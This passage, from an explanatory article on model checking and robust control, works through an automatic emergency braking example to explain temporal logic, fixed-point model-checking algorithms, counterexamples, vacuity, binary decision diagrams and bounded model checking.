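# Model checking and robust control as methods for verifying software and control systems

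## Systems, models and what it means to verify them

Model checking and robust control are two methods for proving that a system will behave as its designers require. In model checking, which comes from computer science, an engineer describes a program or circuit as a formal model and states a property it should have. An algorithm then searches every behaviour of the model for a violation. Robust control comes from control engineering, the field that designs thermostats, autopilots and other devices that measure a physical process and keep correcting it. Engineers use robust control to find correction rules that work even though their equations never exactly match the real process.

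Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson proposed model checking in the United States in the early 1980s, and Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis independently proposed essentially the same method in France. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis recount this history in their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (2009). Robust control developed from the late 1970s, partly as a reaction against design methods that assumed the equations described the system exactly.

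Both methods are used on cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft and insulin pumps, in which software monitors and controls a physical process. A car, for example, can fail because its software has a logic error or because its brakes are weaker than the designer assumed, and an argument for its safety has to cover both possibilities.

### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking uses sensors to detect an imminent crash, then applies the brakes if the driver has not, or adds force if the driver has braked too gently. In 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), decided to require the system on new light vehicles. To justify the requirement, NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* cites nearly 2.2 million police-recorded rear-end crashes involving light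 vehicles in 2019, in which 1,798 people died. Almost all light vehicles now come with some form of the system, according to NHTSA's November 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. In the same release, the agency proposed moving the deadline for meeting the full standard from September 2029 to September 2031.

Control engineers call the physical process the plant. Here the plant is the car's motion towards whatever is in front of it. The controller is the software or circuit that turns measurements of the plant into commands to it. Plant and controller form a closed loop because each affects the other. The braking command changes the speed, which changes the next measurement, which changes the next command. A toaster on a timer is an open loop, because it runs for two minutes however brown the bread is. The state of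 the system is the list of quantities that, together with future commands, determine what happens next. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a simple model needs only the distance d and the speed v.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, work with just this version. Twenty times a second the controller issues a braking command u between 0 (brakes released) and 1 (full braking). Over each step of δ = 0.05 seconds the state changes by

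d′ = d − vδ

v′ = v − (a₀ + a₁u)δ

where a₀ = 2.53 m/s² is the deceleration with the brakes released and a₁ = 5.40 m/s² is what full braking adds. At 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, the first step of full braking takes one metre off the distance and about 0.4 m/s off the speed. The car comes to rest after about 2.5 seconds. The textbook formula v²/2a puts the stopping distance at 25 metres, and the stepwise equations give half a metre more. A car that is only 20 metres away at that speed will hit the obstacle whatever the controller does, so any claim about the controller has to name the starting states it covers.

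In this version neural networks choose u. One network takes a small camera image and estimates the distance, and a second turns that estimate and the speed into a braking command. Both are learned components, meaning parts of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Where an ordinary controller has a rule that somebody wrote and can defend, such as "brake fully once the distance falls below this curve", a learned component has thousands or millions of numbers that a training procedure adjusted until the outputs fitted the examples. Once training stops, the component is a fixed function that a computer can evaluate exactly, but it has no written rule to read, and usually nobody has specified the right output for every possible image. *Safety-Assured Design and Adaptation of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes neural networks as already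 common in perception and increasingly common in planning and control.

### The same brakes as a transition system

A software engineer would probably instead draw the system as a handful of modes with arrows between them. This is a transition system, a set of states with the allowed steps between them. In Clarke and colleagues' definition, each state is also labeled with the basic facts true in it and has at least one successor. A minimal transition system for the brakes has five states.

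| Mode | Possible next modes | What the steps stand for |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | clear, warning | An obstacle may or may not appear |
| Warning | clear, warning, braking | The driver reacts, the danger persists, or the software takes over |
| Braking | clear, braking, stopped, collision | The obstacle moves off, or the braking runs its course |
| Stopped | stopped, clear | The car waits, then drives on |
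| Collision | collision | Nothing further happens in the model |

Most of these modes have several possible successors, and the model gives no rule or probability for choosing among them. Computer scientists call such a model nondeterministic. Designers use nondeterminism to represent what they don't know. For example, the pedestrian may or may not step back, and the designer wants a guarantee that holds either way. A path is any infinite sequence of states that follows the allowed steps.

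The table includes a step from braking to collision because the modes alone do not rule it out. Ruling it out requires distance and speed. Dividing each of those into 100 bands and adding them to the state gives 10,000 combinations, or 50,000 states with the five modes. Every further variable multiplies the count again. The equations represent distance and speed far more compactly, but they leave out the warning, the driver's reaction and the order in which the software does things, so they cannot reveal errors that depend on those.

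### What the system should do

*Safe AI* (2022) gives an intuitive standard for emergency braking: its activation should prevent accidents in prescribed situations, up to some tolerable quantity. Proving that a system meets this standard requires listing the situations, defining an accident and quantifying "tolerable". The result is a specification, which states the required property in a formal language. Model checkers mostly use temporal logic, which expresses what holds always, eventually or until something else happens.

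A safety property requires that something bad never happens, for instance that the system never enters the collision mode. The four-state path clear, warning, braking, collision violates this property. Such a path is called a counterexample, and engineers value it because it shows them where to look. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that every warning eventually leads to clear or stopped. The system in the table violates this too, because a path can stay in the warning mode forever. No finite part of that path proves the violation, since the good event might still happen later. The counterexample therefore has to be an infinite path, which in a finite model means a loop.

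Physical systems usually have to reach a goal and also avoid unsafe states. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) defines a system as safe if every trajectory enters a goal set at some step and no trajectory ever enters an unsafe state. The paper limits the number of steps, so the system must reach the goal by a deadline rather than just eventually, and a finite run that misses the deadline is enough to show that the requirement fails.

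It is easy to write a specification that a useless system satisfies. For example, a car that brakes all the time would satisfy a ban on hitting anything. The US rule, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, therefore bans contact and also limits false activation. In a test with a harmless steel plate on the road, the system may not add 0.25 g or more of deceleration to what the driver's own braking produces.

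Control engineers usually start from a different requirement, stability. A closed loop is stable if, after a small push away from its intended state, it stays near that state and settles back. Adaptive cruise control, for example, holds a chosen gap to the car in front. Suppose each correction subtracts k times the current error e in the gap, so that the next error is e′ = (1 − k)e. With k = 0.5, the error halves each time. With k = 1.5, the car overshoots, but each swing is half as large as the last. With k = 2.5, the controller reacts so strongly that each swing is one and a half times as large as the last, and the loop is unstable.

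### Testing some behaviours, proving a claim about all

Standard No. 127 relies on track tests. In the test with a stopped vehicle ahead and no help from the driver, the tester picks a speed between 10 and 80 km/h and approaches from five seconds away. The car passes if it stops without contact. The test conditions in the eCFR include a dry, high-friction surface, a slope of at most 1 per cent, an air temperature between 0 and 40 °C, and no rain or fog. Such tests do find weaknesses. For example, NHTSA reports that in preliminary tests, 2025 models struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light.

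Each test run of a car's brakes checks only one combination of speed, temperature, road surface and other conditions. People fill in the rest by intuition. If a car stops from 60 km/h and from 70 km/h, they assume it also stops from 65 km/h. This assumption is reasonable for brake pads but less so for software, where one wrong comparison can change the car's behaviour at 65 km/h and at no other speed.

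A proof leaves the speed as an unknown, so it covers every value at once. The stopping formula is a small example. If full braking at deceleration a begins while d is greater than v²/2a, the car stops short of the obstacle, and this holds for infinitely many starting states. For larger systems, software does the reasoning. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual arrangement, in which a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property, and returns whether the property holds, typically with a counterexample if it doesn't.

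Both methods prove a property for every member of a set. In model checking, the set contains all paths of a nondeterministic model. In robust control, the designer specifies an uncertainty set, which is a collection of plants around the nominal one, and shows that a single controller works for all of them.

For the brakes, the set might contain every car whose deceleration under full braking is between 5 and 8 m/s². From 20 m/s, the best of these cars needs 25 metres to stop and the worst needs 40. A controller that waits until 30 metres away to brake works on a good car with dry tyres but fails on others in the set. One that brakes at 45 metres works for all of them, but it brakes earlier than most of them need.

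Stability behaves in the same way. Suppose the cruise-control car responds up to 20 per cent more or less strongly than its designer expected, so that the next error is (1 − pk)e with p anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. A setting of k = 1.8 is stable on the nominal car, where p = 1, and each swing is 0.8 times the last. At p = 1.2 each swing is 1.16 times the last, and the loop is unstable. Stability for the whole set requires k below about 1.67. (Engineers call the slack of this kind in a loop its gain margin.)

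Real uncertainty sets have more dimensions. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) lists initial separation, speeds, vehicle dynamics, reaction times and road surface among the factors that affect safe braking. Zhu and colleagues add sensor noise, perception errors, and disturbances to the hardware that runs the software. It also matters whether an unknown quantity stays fixed. A car's mass is unknown but constant during one braking manoeuvre, while the road's grip can change from metre to metre. A proof that lets the quantity change at every step also covers the constant case, but not the reverse. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved the stronger kind of result, showing that a car in a single highway lane avoids collisions on a trip of any length even though its reaction time and brake force can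 vary along the way.

### Over-approximation

A system's reachable set is the set of all states it can get into from its allowed starting states. A safety proof shows that this set contains no bad states. Computing the reachable set exactly is usually impractical or impossible, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, a simpler set that contains every reachable state and perhaps some unreachable ones. If the over-approximation contains no bad states, neither does the reachable set, so the system is safe. If it does contain bad states, the result may be a false alarm, because the system may never be able to reach them.

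The braking car illustrates this. It takes about 2.5 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, and its speed never exceeds 20 m/s during that time, so it covers at most 50 metres. This bound ignores the fact that the car is slowing down, but it still proves that a car starting 60 metres away is safe. For a car starting 40 metres away it raises a false alarm, since the car needs only 25 metres to stop. A finer approximation removes the false alarm. If the braking is split into two equal time intervals, the speed is at most 20 m/s in the first and 10 m/s in the second, which gives a bound of about 38 metres and proves that the car starting 40 metres away is also safe.

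Verifiers can raise a great many alarms on harder problems. Akinwande and colleagues divide the starting distances and speeds of their braking benchmark into 10,000 cells. The best earlier verifier had proved 2,669 cells safe, found crashes in 3,463 and left 3,868 undecided. Their own procedure, which refines its approximations and also works backwards from the crash, decided every cell and proved all but one of the 3,868 safe. It took 1,043 GPU hours, about 1,030 of them on those 3,868 cells.

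Engineers also have to model the environment, and they usually choose a model that allows more behaviors than the real environment does. Seshia and colleagues argue that for a car in rush-hour traffic, this is likely to produce so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice.

### The model and the machine

A proof about a model applies to the machine only to the extent that the model includes the machine's behaviour. Lee and Seshia's textbook *Introduction to embedded systems* explains that one can assert that a model is determinate, meaning that the same inputs will always produce the same outputs, but cannot assert this absolutely of a physical device.

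The braking equations describe one kind of car on one kind of road. The deceleration they assume with the brakes released is high for a coasting car, and they do not account for ice. If ice limits the real deceleration to 2 m/s², the car needs 100 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The proof that 26 metres are enough remains correct, but it no longer applies to this car. The designer can either widen the uncertainty set to include ice, and must then find a controller that can handle it, or state that ice is excluded and warn the driver.

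Mismatches turn up well before anyone builds a machine. Prebet and colleagues worked from a published case study that supplied both a written specification and a driving simulator, and found the two inconsistent. They tried to repair the inconsistencies but still found numerous counterexamples. The gap is wider for the camera-based brakes, because no equation gives the image a camera will record at a given distance. Akinwande and colleagues replaced the camera with a trained image generator and proved their results about this substitute. They measured how closely the generated images matched frames not used in training, but those frames also came from a simulator, and no theorem connects the generator to a real camera.

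## How a model checker decides whether a property holds

Even a transition system with five states can have infinitely many infinitely long paths, so no computer can go through them one by one. A computer can go through the five states, so model-checking algorithms turn a question about paths into a calculation on sets of states. For this to work, the engineer has to write the property in a language with an exact meaning.

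### Temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to the "and", "or", "not" and "implies" of ordinary logic. Vardi's *The Rise and Fall of Linear Temporal Logic* traces it to the philosopher Arthur Prior, who developed it in the 1950s out of an interest in free will and foreknowledge. In 1977 the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed using it for programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems. These programs never produce a final result to check, so a specification has to describe what they do while running.

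The basic operators are these:

| Operator | Symbol | Meaning at a given step of a path |
|---|---|---|
| always p | G p | p is true now and at every later step |
| eventually p | F p | p is true now or at some later step |
| next p | X p | p is true at the following step |
| p until q | p U q | q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that |

In linear-time logic (LTL), a formula describes a single path, and a system satisfies the formula if all its paths do. For example, G(obstacle seen → F braking) means that whenever the car sees an obstacle, it brakes at that moment or later.

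In 1958 Saul Kripke suggested in a letter to Arthur Prior that, if the future is open, time forms a tree in which each moment has several possible next moments. Computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic, describes such trees. Every temporal operator in CTL follows a path quantifier, either A ("on every path from here") or E ("on at least one path from here"). AF braking means that braking is inevitable, and EF braking means that it is possible. The property about obstacles becomes AG(obstacle seen → AF braking).

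The LTL and CTL versions of this property are equivalent, but each logic can express things that the other cannot. The CTL formula AG EF clear means that wherever the car ends up, some route leads back to the clear state. Clarke and colleagues give a similar example, a system that can always restart, and note that LTL cannot express it. This is because an LTL formula has to hold on every path, so if it holds for a system, it still holds after a designer deletes some of the paths. AG EF clear can fail after such a deletion. Suppose a stopped car can either stay stopped or return to clear. If the designer deletes the step to clear, the car gets stuck and the property fails, even though every remaining path was there before.

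LTL can express some properties that CTL cannot, such as "eventually always", written FG. Take a car whose main sensor may fail once, after which a backup takes over and never fails. On every path, the car eventually has a working sensor permanently, because either the main one never fails or the backup takes over. The closest CTL formula, AF AG working, is false here. It requires every path to reach a point from which failure is impossible, but no such point exists on the path where the main sensor keeps working, because it could always fail at the next step. Katoen (2019), in *Branching Time Versus Linear Time*, lists "eventually always" among the properties that no CTL formula captures. A larger logic, CTL*, contains both LTL and CTL.

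### The CTL algorithm

A CTL model checker computes, for each part of the formula, the set of states in which that part is true, starting with the smallest parts and working outwards. Jackson (2023) sets out the rules in *CTL Model Checking*. For a basic fact such as "braking", the set contains every state labelled with that fact. The checker handles "not" by taking the complement of a set, "and" by taking the intersection of two sets, and "or" by taking their union.

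Temporal operators also require computing the predecessors of a set of states. For any set of states Y, let pre∀(Y) be the set of states whose successors all lie in Y, and let pre∃(Y) be the set of states with at least one successor in Y. If Y is the set of states that satisfy a formula φ, then pre∀(Y) and pre∃(Y) are the sets of states that satisfy AX φ and EX φ, the two versions of "next".

"Eventually" takes repeated steps. Braking is inevitable from a state if the car is already braking there, or if braking is inevitable from every successor. This definition is circular, but the algorithm can still use it by starting from the empty set and applying the definition again and again. To compute AF p, where [p] is the set of states in which p is true:

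Y₀ = ∅

Yᵢ₊₁ = [p] ∪ pre∀(Yᵢ)

Y₁ contains the states where p is already true. Y₂ adds the states from which p is certain after one step, Y₃ adds those from which p is certain within two steps, and so on. The set never loses a state, so in a model with n states it can grow at most n times. Once a round adds nothing, the set is a fixed point, meaning that applying the rule again leaves it unchanged.

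"Always" works the other way round. To compute AG p, the algorithm starts with all the states and removes those that fail:

Z₀ = all states

Zᵢ₊₁ = [p] ∩ pre∀(Zᵢ)

The first round removes the states where p is false, and each later round removes the states that can step to a state already removed. The same rules apply to EF and EG, with pre∃ in place of pre∀. The system satisfies the whole formula if the final set contains all the starting states.

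### A brake controller worked by hand

The following controller has a fault. It normally brakes when its sensor detects an obstacle, but the sensor may crash at that moment and restart. After the restart, the sensor detects the obstacle again.

| State | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| Clear | clear, obstacle seen |
| Obstacle seen | braking, sensor restarting |
| Braking | clear, stopped |
| Stopped | stopped, clear |
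| Sensor restarting | obstacle seen |

The car starts in the state "clear", and the property is AG(obstacle seen → AF braking). The algorithm begins with the innermost part, AF braking. The table shows each round for this design and for a repaired one. In the repaired design, the controller brakes as a precaution after every restart, so "sensor restarting" leads only to braking.

| Round | Faulty design | Repaired design |
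|---|---|---|
| Y₀ | empty | empty |
| Y₁ | braking | braking |
| Y₂ | braking | braking, sensor restarting |
| Y₃ | – | braking, sensor restarting, obstacle seen |
| Y₄ | – | braking, sensor restarting, obstacle seen |

In the faulty design, the second round adds no states to the set. "Obstacle seen" can lead to either braking or "sensor restarting", and "sensor restarting" is outside the set. "Sensor restarting" leads only to "obstacle seen", which is also outside. Braking is therefore inevitable only when the car is already braking.

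The next part of the formula is the implication "obstacle seen → AF braking". An implication is true wherever its first half is false, so this one holds in clear, braking, stopped and sensor restarting. It fails in "obstacle seen", where AF braking is false. For the outer AG, the algorithm starts with all five states and removes "obstacle seen" in the first round. The second round removes clear and sensor restarting, which can both step to "obstacle seen". The third removes braking and stopped, which can both step to clear. No states are left, so the property fails from every state, including the starting one.

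In the repaired design, "sensor restarting" joins the set in the second round because its only successor is "braking". "Obstacle seen" joins in the third, when both its successors are in the set. "Clear" and "stopped" never join, because the car can stay in either forever without braking. Their absence doesn't violate the property, which requires braking only after an obstacle. The implication now holds in all five states, so the outer AG removes no states and the property holds.

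The final set for the faulty design also yields the counterexample. In any state outside the set, the car is not braking, and at least one successor is also outside, since otherwise the algorithm would have added the state. The model checker can keep moving to such a successor, and with finitely many states it must eventually repeat one. Here it moves from "obstacle seen" to "sensor restarting" and back to "obstacle seen". Putting the step from "clear" to "obstacle seen" first gives a path on which the car sees an obstacle and keeps restarting its sensor forever without braking.

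The algorithm starts from the empty set so that it finds the smallest fixed point. In the faulty design, the set containing braking, obstacle seen and sensor restarting is also a fixed point of the AF rule. It includes "obstacle seen" because it includes "sensor restarting", and vice versa, although neither guarantees braking. The smallest fixed point excludes this circular support. Clarke and colleagues note that least fixed points capture only finite behaviour, and something that happens "eventually" must happen after finitely many steps.

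### The automata method for LTL

An LTL formula describes whole paths, so a set of states is not enough to evaluate it. In *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Automatic Program Verification (Preliminary Report)*, Vardi and Wolper (1986) proposed translating the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the paths satisfying it. They used a Büchi automaton, named after the logician Richard Büchi, which is a transition system that reads a path one state at a time. Some of its own states are marked as accepting, and it accepts a path if it can visit an accepting state infinitely often while reading the path.

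The model checker builds an automaton for the negation of the property. It can then search a graph for one path that violates the property, instead of having to show directly that every path satisfies it.

For the brakes, a bad path is one on which the car sees an obstacle and never brakes afterwards. An automaton with two states, idle and pending, recognises such paths. It starts in idle and can stay there whatever it reads. When it reads "obstacle seen", it may also move to pending, the accepting state, where it can stay as long as the car doesn't brake. If the car brakes, the automaton has no allowed move and that attempt ends. The choice of when to move to pending is necessary because a car might brake for ten obstacles and fail to brake for the eleventh. The automaton accepts the path if at least one choice lets it stay in pending forever.

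The model checker then runs the controller and the automaton side by side, which gives a combined system with at most 5 × 2 = 10 states. A bad path exists exactly when the combined system can reach a loop that passes through an accepting state. In the faulty design, such a loop alternates between "obstacle seen" and "sensor restarting" while the automaton stays in pending. In the repaired design, every run that enters pending ends within two steps because the car brakes, so there is no accepting loop and the property holds.

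### Running times

The first CTL algorithm took time proportional to the length of the formula times the square of the model's size, where size counts both states and steps. Clarke and colleagues report that a later version is linear in both the formula's length and the model's size. For AF, an algorithm can save this time by counting, for each state, the successors not yet in the set. Whenever a state joins the set, the algorithm lowers the count of each predecessor, and a predecessor joins when its count reaches zero. The algorithm then handles each step of the model only once, while the simple method re-examines the whole model in every round.

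LTL model checking also takes time linear in the size of the model, but exponential in the length of the formula, because the automaton for a formula of length n can have around 2ⁿ states. This is often tolerable in practice because formulas are usually short, even when models are large.

These figures compare CTL and LTL formulas of the same length. For years they were a standard argument for CTL, but Katoen shows that an LTL formula can be exponentially shorter than any CTL equivalent. The proof uses routes through a network that visit every point exactly once. A fairly short LTL formula can state that no such route exists. The obvious CTL formula lists every order of the points, which is 3,628,800 for ten points, and no CTL formula of moderate length can state this unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. In a 1998 talk, Vardi called the computational advantage of branching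 time "perhaps illusory" and argued that linear-time verification is often easier.

The dispute peaked after 2000, when the electronics industry chose a standard language for specifying hardware properties. IBM's candidate was based on branching time and Intel's on linear time. The resulting standard, PSL, is essentially LTL with regular expressions, clocks and resets, plus an optional branching-time extension. Vardi, who had worked on Intel's candidate, calls this a political win for IBM and a technical win for Intel. Clarke, who had introduced CTL with Emerson, wrote in a 2009 email that he no longer wanted to be considered a proponent of branching time.

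Both methods are linear in the size of the model, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. Clarke and colleagues wrote in 2009 that listing states one by one may be adequate for about a million states.

### Why counterexamples made the method popular

Before model checking, verifying a program usually meant constructing a proof by hand. If the attempt failed, the engineer often couldn't tell whether the program was wrong or the proof needed a better idea. When a property fails, a model checker can produce a counterexample, which is a concrete run of the system that violates the property. Clarke and colleagues point out that most programs are wrong, so a method that finds errors is useful before anyone has a correct program to verify. They add that some people use model checkers only for the counterexamples. The first CTL model checker, EMC, didn't produce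 counterexamples, but Michael Browne added the feature to its successor in 1984.

For circuits, the commercial tool JasperGold gives each counterexample as a list of the inputs at each clock cycle that take the circuit from reset to the violation. In *Verify the Verifier* (2026), a language model turns each list into a test for an ordinary simulator, which gives a second, independent check of the bug. Some failures cannot be shown by a single run. For example, the property EF braking fails when no path reaches braking.

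Engineers still have to judge whether a counterexample is realistic. An engineer who receives the looping path for the faulty brakes might object that no real sensor restarts forever, and add a fairness assumption to exclude unrealistic infinite paths. For example, they could consider only paths on which the car is infinitely often in a state other than "obstacle seen" or "sensor restarting". The faulty design satisfies the property on those paths, because the only way out of the loop is to brake.

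In LTL, the engineer can write into the formula the assumption that the sensor does not stay broken forever. CTL's quantifiers cannot select only the paths that satisfy this assumption, so CTL tools take it as a separate input and use a modified algorithm. Jackson describes one such algorithm, which runs a complete fixed-point calculation within each round of another. The assumption may be unwise, because it excludes permanent sensor failure from the analysis, a failure that a brake designer should worry about.

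### What a "holds" verdict means

When a model checker reports that a property holds, every path of the model that meets the fairness assumptions, if there are any, satisfies the formula. For the repaired brakes, this means that braking always follows an obstacle within two steps. This doesn't guarantee that the car brakes in time, because a step in this model has no duration. If a restart takes four seconds, the car may hit the obstacle even though the property holds. The formula also doesn't require the car to stop.

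Someone has to notice missing requirements. According to Clarke and colleagues, software can check automatically whether requirements contradict each other, but there is no consensus on what it means for a set of requirements to be complete.

The model checker could also have a bug. A counterexample is easy to confirm, since a simulator can replay it. When the checker reports that a property holds, there is no run to replay, so some tools supply a certificate that a simpler program can check. For a safety property, the certificate can be a set of states that includes every starting state, excludes every bad state, and has no step leading out of it. The Hardware Model Checking Competition made certificates mandatory in 2024. Froleyks, Yu and colleagues found in *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* that tools could produce compact certificates and that checking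 them added very little work.

Certificates for general CTL properties can be impractically long. In *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026), the model checker records its calculation instead of sending a certificate, and a separate checking program tests the record with random questions. The method encodes the logical formulas as polynomials because two different polynomials of low degree give different values at almost every point, so the checking program is very unlikely to accept a false claim. In their experiments, the chance of accepting a wrong answer was below one in three million, and the checking program took at most 3.6 seconds. Solving took almost six times as long on average as with the established tool NuSMV.

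A model checker can work correctly and still return a useless verdict, because a mistake in the model can make a property hold trivially. Suppose the engineer who built the faulty brake model forgot the step from clear to "obstacle seen". The car then stays in clear forever. The restart loop is still in the model, but no path can reach it, and AG(obstacle seen → AF braking) holds because an implication is true whenever its first half is false. Computer scientists call this vacuous truth. Engineers usually catch it by also checking EF obstacle seen, which fails here and exposes the missing step. JasperGold runs a check of this kind for every property that has a trigger.

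Vacuous properties are common when language models write the specifications. In *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation*, Mali and Karfa (2026) ran two AI-based frameworks on two circuit designs and found that 22 to 33 per cent of the generated properties were vacuous. Many referred to signals that didn't exist in the circuit, so their triggers could never occur. These properties also inflated the coverage scores that engineers use to judge how thoroughly they have checked a design.

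A model can also pass the checker without proving much for reasons other than a trigger that never occurs. In *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), three language models from 2025 wrote formal models of systems from English descriptions. Of 300 attempts, 30 passed the model checker, and only 12 of those were substantive. Nine of the other formal models never left their initial state. The remaining nine did change state, but the property checked only that variables had the right type, for instance that a counter was a number.

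Vacuity is sometimes harmless. For example, if a manufacturer sells a chip with one feature switched off, properties about that feature hold vacuously. Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers do not regard every vacuity a tool detects as a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity take a lot of computation to check, so a user may wait a long time for a warning that doesn't matter to them.

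## Coping with too many states

A model checker can list the states of a small model one by one, but each extra bit of memory can double their number. A design with 20 bits can have about a million states, and one with 40 bits about a trillion. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components or variables, a problem computer scientists call state explosion.

A system of n components with m states each can have up to mⁿ global states, because any combination of component states may occur. One copy of the five-state brake controller is trivial to check, but ten copies running side by side have up to 5¹⁰ states, or about 9.8 million, and twenty have up to about 95 trillion. Data also increases the number of states exponentially. An n-bit counter has 2ⁿ states, so a 64-bit counter has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

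No algorithm is likely to handle large numbers of states efficiently in every case. A model checker receives a short description of a system, such as a circuit or a program, that defines the states without listing them. Such a description can encode any computation that fits in a modest amount of memory, with "the answer is yes" as the bad state. A checker that was fast on every description would therefore solve all such problems quickly. Clarke and colleagues note that this is impossible unless P = PSPACE, meaning that every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory is also solvable in polynomial time. Practical methods instead exploit regularities that real designs often have, and they fail on designs without them.

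### Binary decision diagrams

An engineer can describe a set of states by a condition instead of a list. For a 100-bit register, the condition "the first bit is 1" describes 2⁹⁹ states. Symbolic model checking runs the fixed-point algorithm on such conditions. Kenneth McMillan, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, had the idea in the autumn of 1987. To store the conditions compactly, he used the binary decision diagram (BDD), which Randal Bryant had developed for Boolean functions.

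A BDD is a flowchart that tests variables in a fixed order and ends in "true" or "false". Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1992), in *Symbolic Model Checking*, give the example (a ∧ b) ∨ (c ∧ d). A truth table has 16 rows, but the diagram needs only four tests. It tests a and then b, and ends in "true" if both are true. If either is false, it continues at the same test of c, followed by d. Sharing identical parts in this way, and dropping tests that make no difference, leaves exactly one diagram for each function and variable order.

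The checker takes one diagram for the starting states and another for the transition relation R(s, s′), which is true when the system can step from s to s′. The states with at least one successor in a set Y are then those that satisfy

∃s′ ( R(s, s′) ∧ Y(s′) )

The checker computes this directly on the diagrams, for all the states in Y at once. Equal sets have identical diagrams, so it can immediately detect when a round has added no new states. The output is still a verdict and, if the property fails, usually a counterexample.

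Early experiments handled more than 10²⁰ states, and later refinements passed 10¹²⁰. Burch and colleagues describe a test on a simple processor pipeline, which starts new instructions before finishing earlier ones. With 12-bit registers, the pipeline had about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. An 8-bit version took about 22 minutes to check on a workstation of the time, and its transition relation needed 42,000 nodes.

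These counts are a poor measure of difficulty, since a diagram with a single test can represent 2⁹⁹ states. McMillan's thesis, also called *Symbolic Model Checking* (1992), provides better evidence. It applied the method to a commercial multiprocessor whose cache protocol, the rules that keep processors' copies of the same data consistent, contained subtle errors. These errors arose only after complicated sequences of events that random simulation would have been very unlikely to produce.

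The size of a BDD depends heavily on the order of the variables. For a longer version of the earlier formula, (a₁ ∧ b₁) ∨ … ∨ (a₂₀ ∧ b₂₀), the diagram has 40 tests if each a comes just before its b. If all the a's come first, it has 2,097,150 tests, because it needs a separate branch for every combination of a's. For the pipeline, Burch and colleagues grouped the variables by bit position. Only a few control signals and an arithmetic carry pass from one position to the next, so the diagram grew linearly with the width of the registers.

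In multiplication, the middle bit of the product depends on nearly all the bits of both inputs, and its BDD is exponentially large under every variable ordering. Burch and colleagues expected that adding a multiply instruction to their pipeline would quickly make the BDD unmanageable.

### Partial-order reduction

Concurrency also adds states, because threads usually run without a common clock and their steps can occur in many orders. If eight threads each have one step to take, there are 40,320 possible orders, and across all of them the program can pass through 256 different states.

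Most of these orders may be equivalent. Two steps are independent if taking them in either order leads to the same state, as when one thread updates the radio and another adjusts the mirrors. At each state of a concurrent program, partial-order reduction explores only some of the available steps and postpones those that are independent of them. If all eight steps are independent, the checker needs only one order and visits nine states. The reduced transition system is smaller, but checking it gives the same result. Gerard Holzmann's model checker SPIN uses a version of this method.

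The property also limits what the checker can leave out. Suppose one thread applies the brakes and another switches on the brake lights. The final state is the same in either order. But if the property is that the brake lights are never on unless the car is braking, a run violates it only if the lights come on first, so the checker has to explore both orders.

The method saves little when threads constantly read and write the same data. Burch and colleagues point out that it also doesn't help with ordinary clocked circuits, because their parts all change state together, leaving no interleavings to remove.

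Concurrent systems remain hard even for tools that can combine several techniques. *Model Checking Contest, Results for 2026* (Kordon, Dal Zilio and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with 1,953 instances of such systems, expressed as Petri nets, a notation in which tokens move between places. The tools had to compute verdicts on formulas, counts of states and similar values, and together they computed 79 per cent of them.

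### Bounded model checking

Bounded model checking looks only for counterexamples up to a chosen length k. It turns the question into a single Boolean formula. Let I be true of the starting states, B of the bad states, and R of the allowed steps as before. A path of at most k steps to a bad state exists exactly when some choice of states s₀ to sₖ makes this formula true:

I(s₀) ∧ R(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ R(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ( B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ) )

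Each state is a list of bits, so the formula contains a separate copy of every bit for every step. Engineers call this unrolling the system. They give the formula to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values for the variables that make the formula true or proves that none exist. Any values it finds give the counterexample step by step. For a liveness property, the formula instead describes a loop, in which the last state must have a step back to some state on the path and the good event must be absent throughout.

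Satisfiability is an NP-complete problem, so solvers presumably need exponential time on some formulas, but they are often fast on formulas from real circuits. Clarke and colleagues cite a result by Armin Biere on a circuit with 9,510 latches (one-bit memory elements) and 9,499 inputs. The number of conceivable states, 2⁹⁵¹⁰, has 2,863 digits. The unrolled formula had about 4 million variables and 12 million clauses, and the solver found the shortest bug, of length 37, in 69 seconds.

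If the solver finds nothing, the circuit has no bug within k steps, but it may have one later. For example, suppose a 32-bit counter starts at zero, goes up by one at each step and causes a fault at its highest value. The fault occurs after 4,294,967,295 steps, so a search to depth 1,000 would miss it.

In a finite model, the shortest path to any reachable bad state is no longer than the model's diameter, the greatest distance between any two connected states. A search to that depth will therefore find a bad state if the system can reach one. However, the diameter is hard to compute from a circuit description. Clarke and colleagues note that the bounds engineers can compute are often so large that the formula becomes intractable before the search reaches them.

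### Turning a bounded search into a proof

Induction can cover every depth at once. A property is inductive if it holds in the starting states and every allowed step from a state where it holds leads to a state where it also holds. Checking this involves only a single step of the system.

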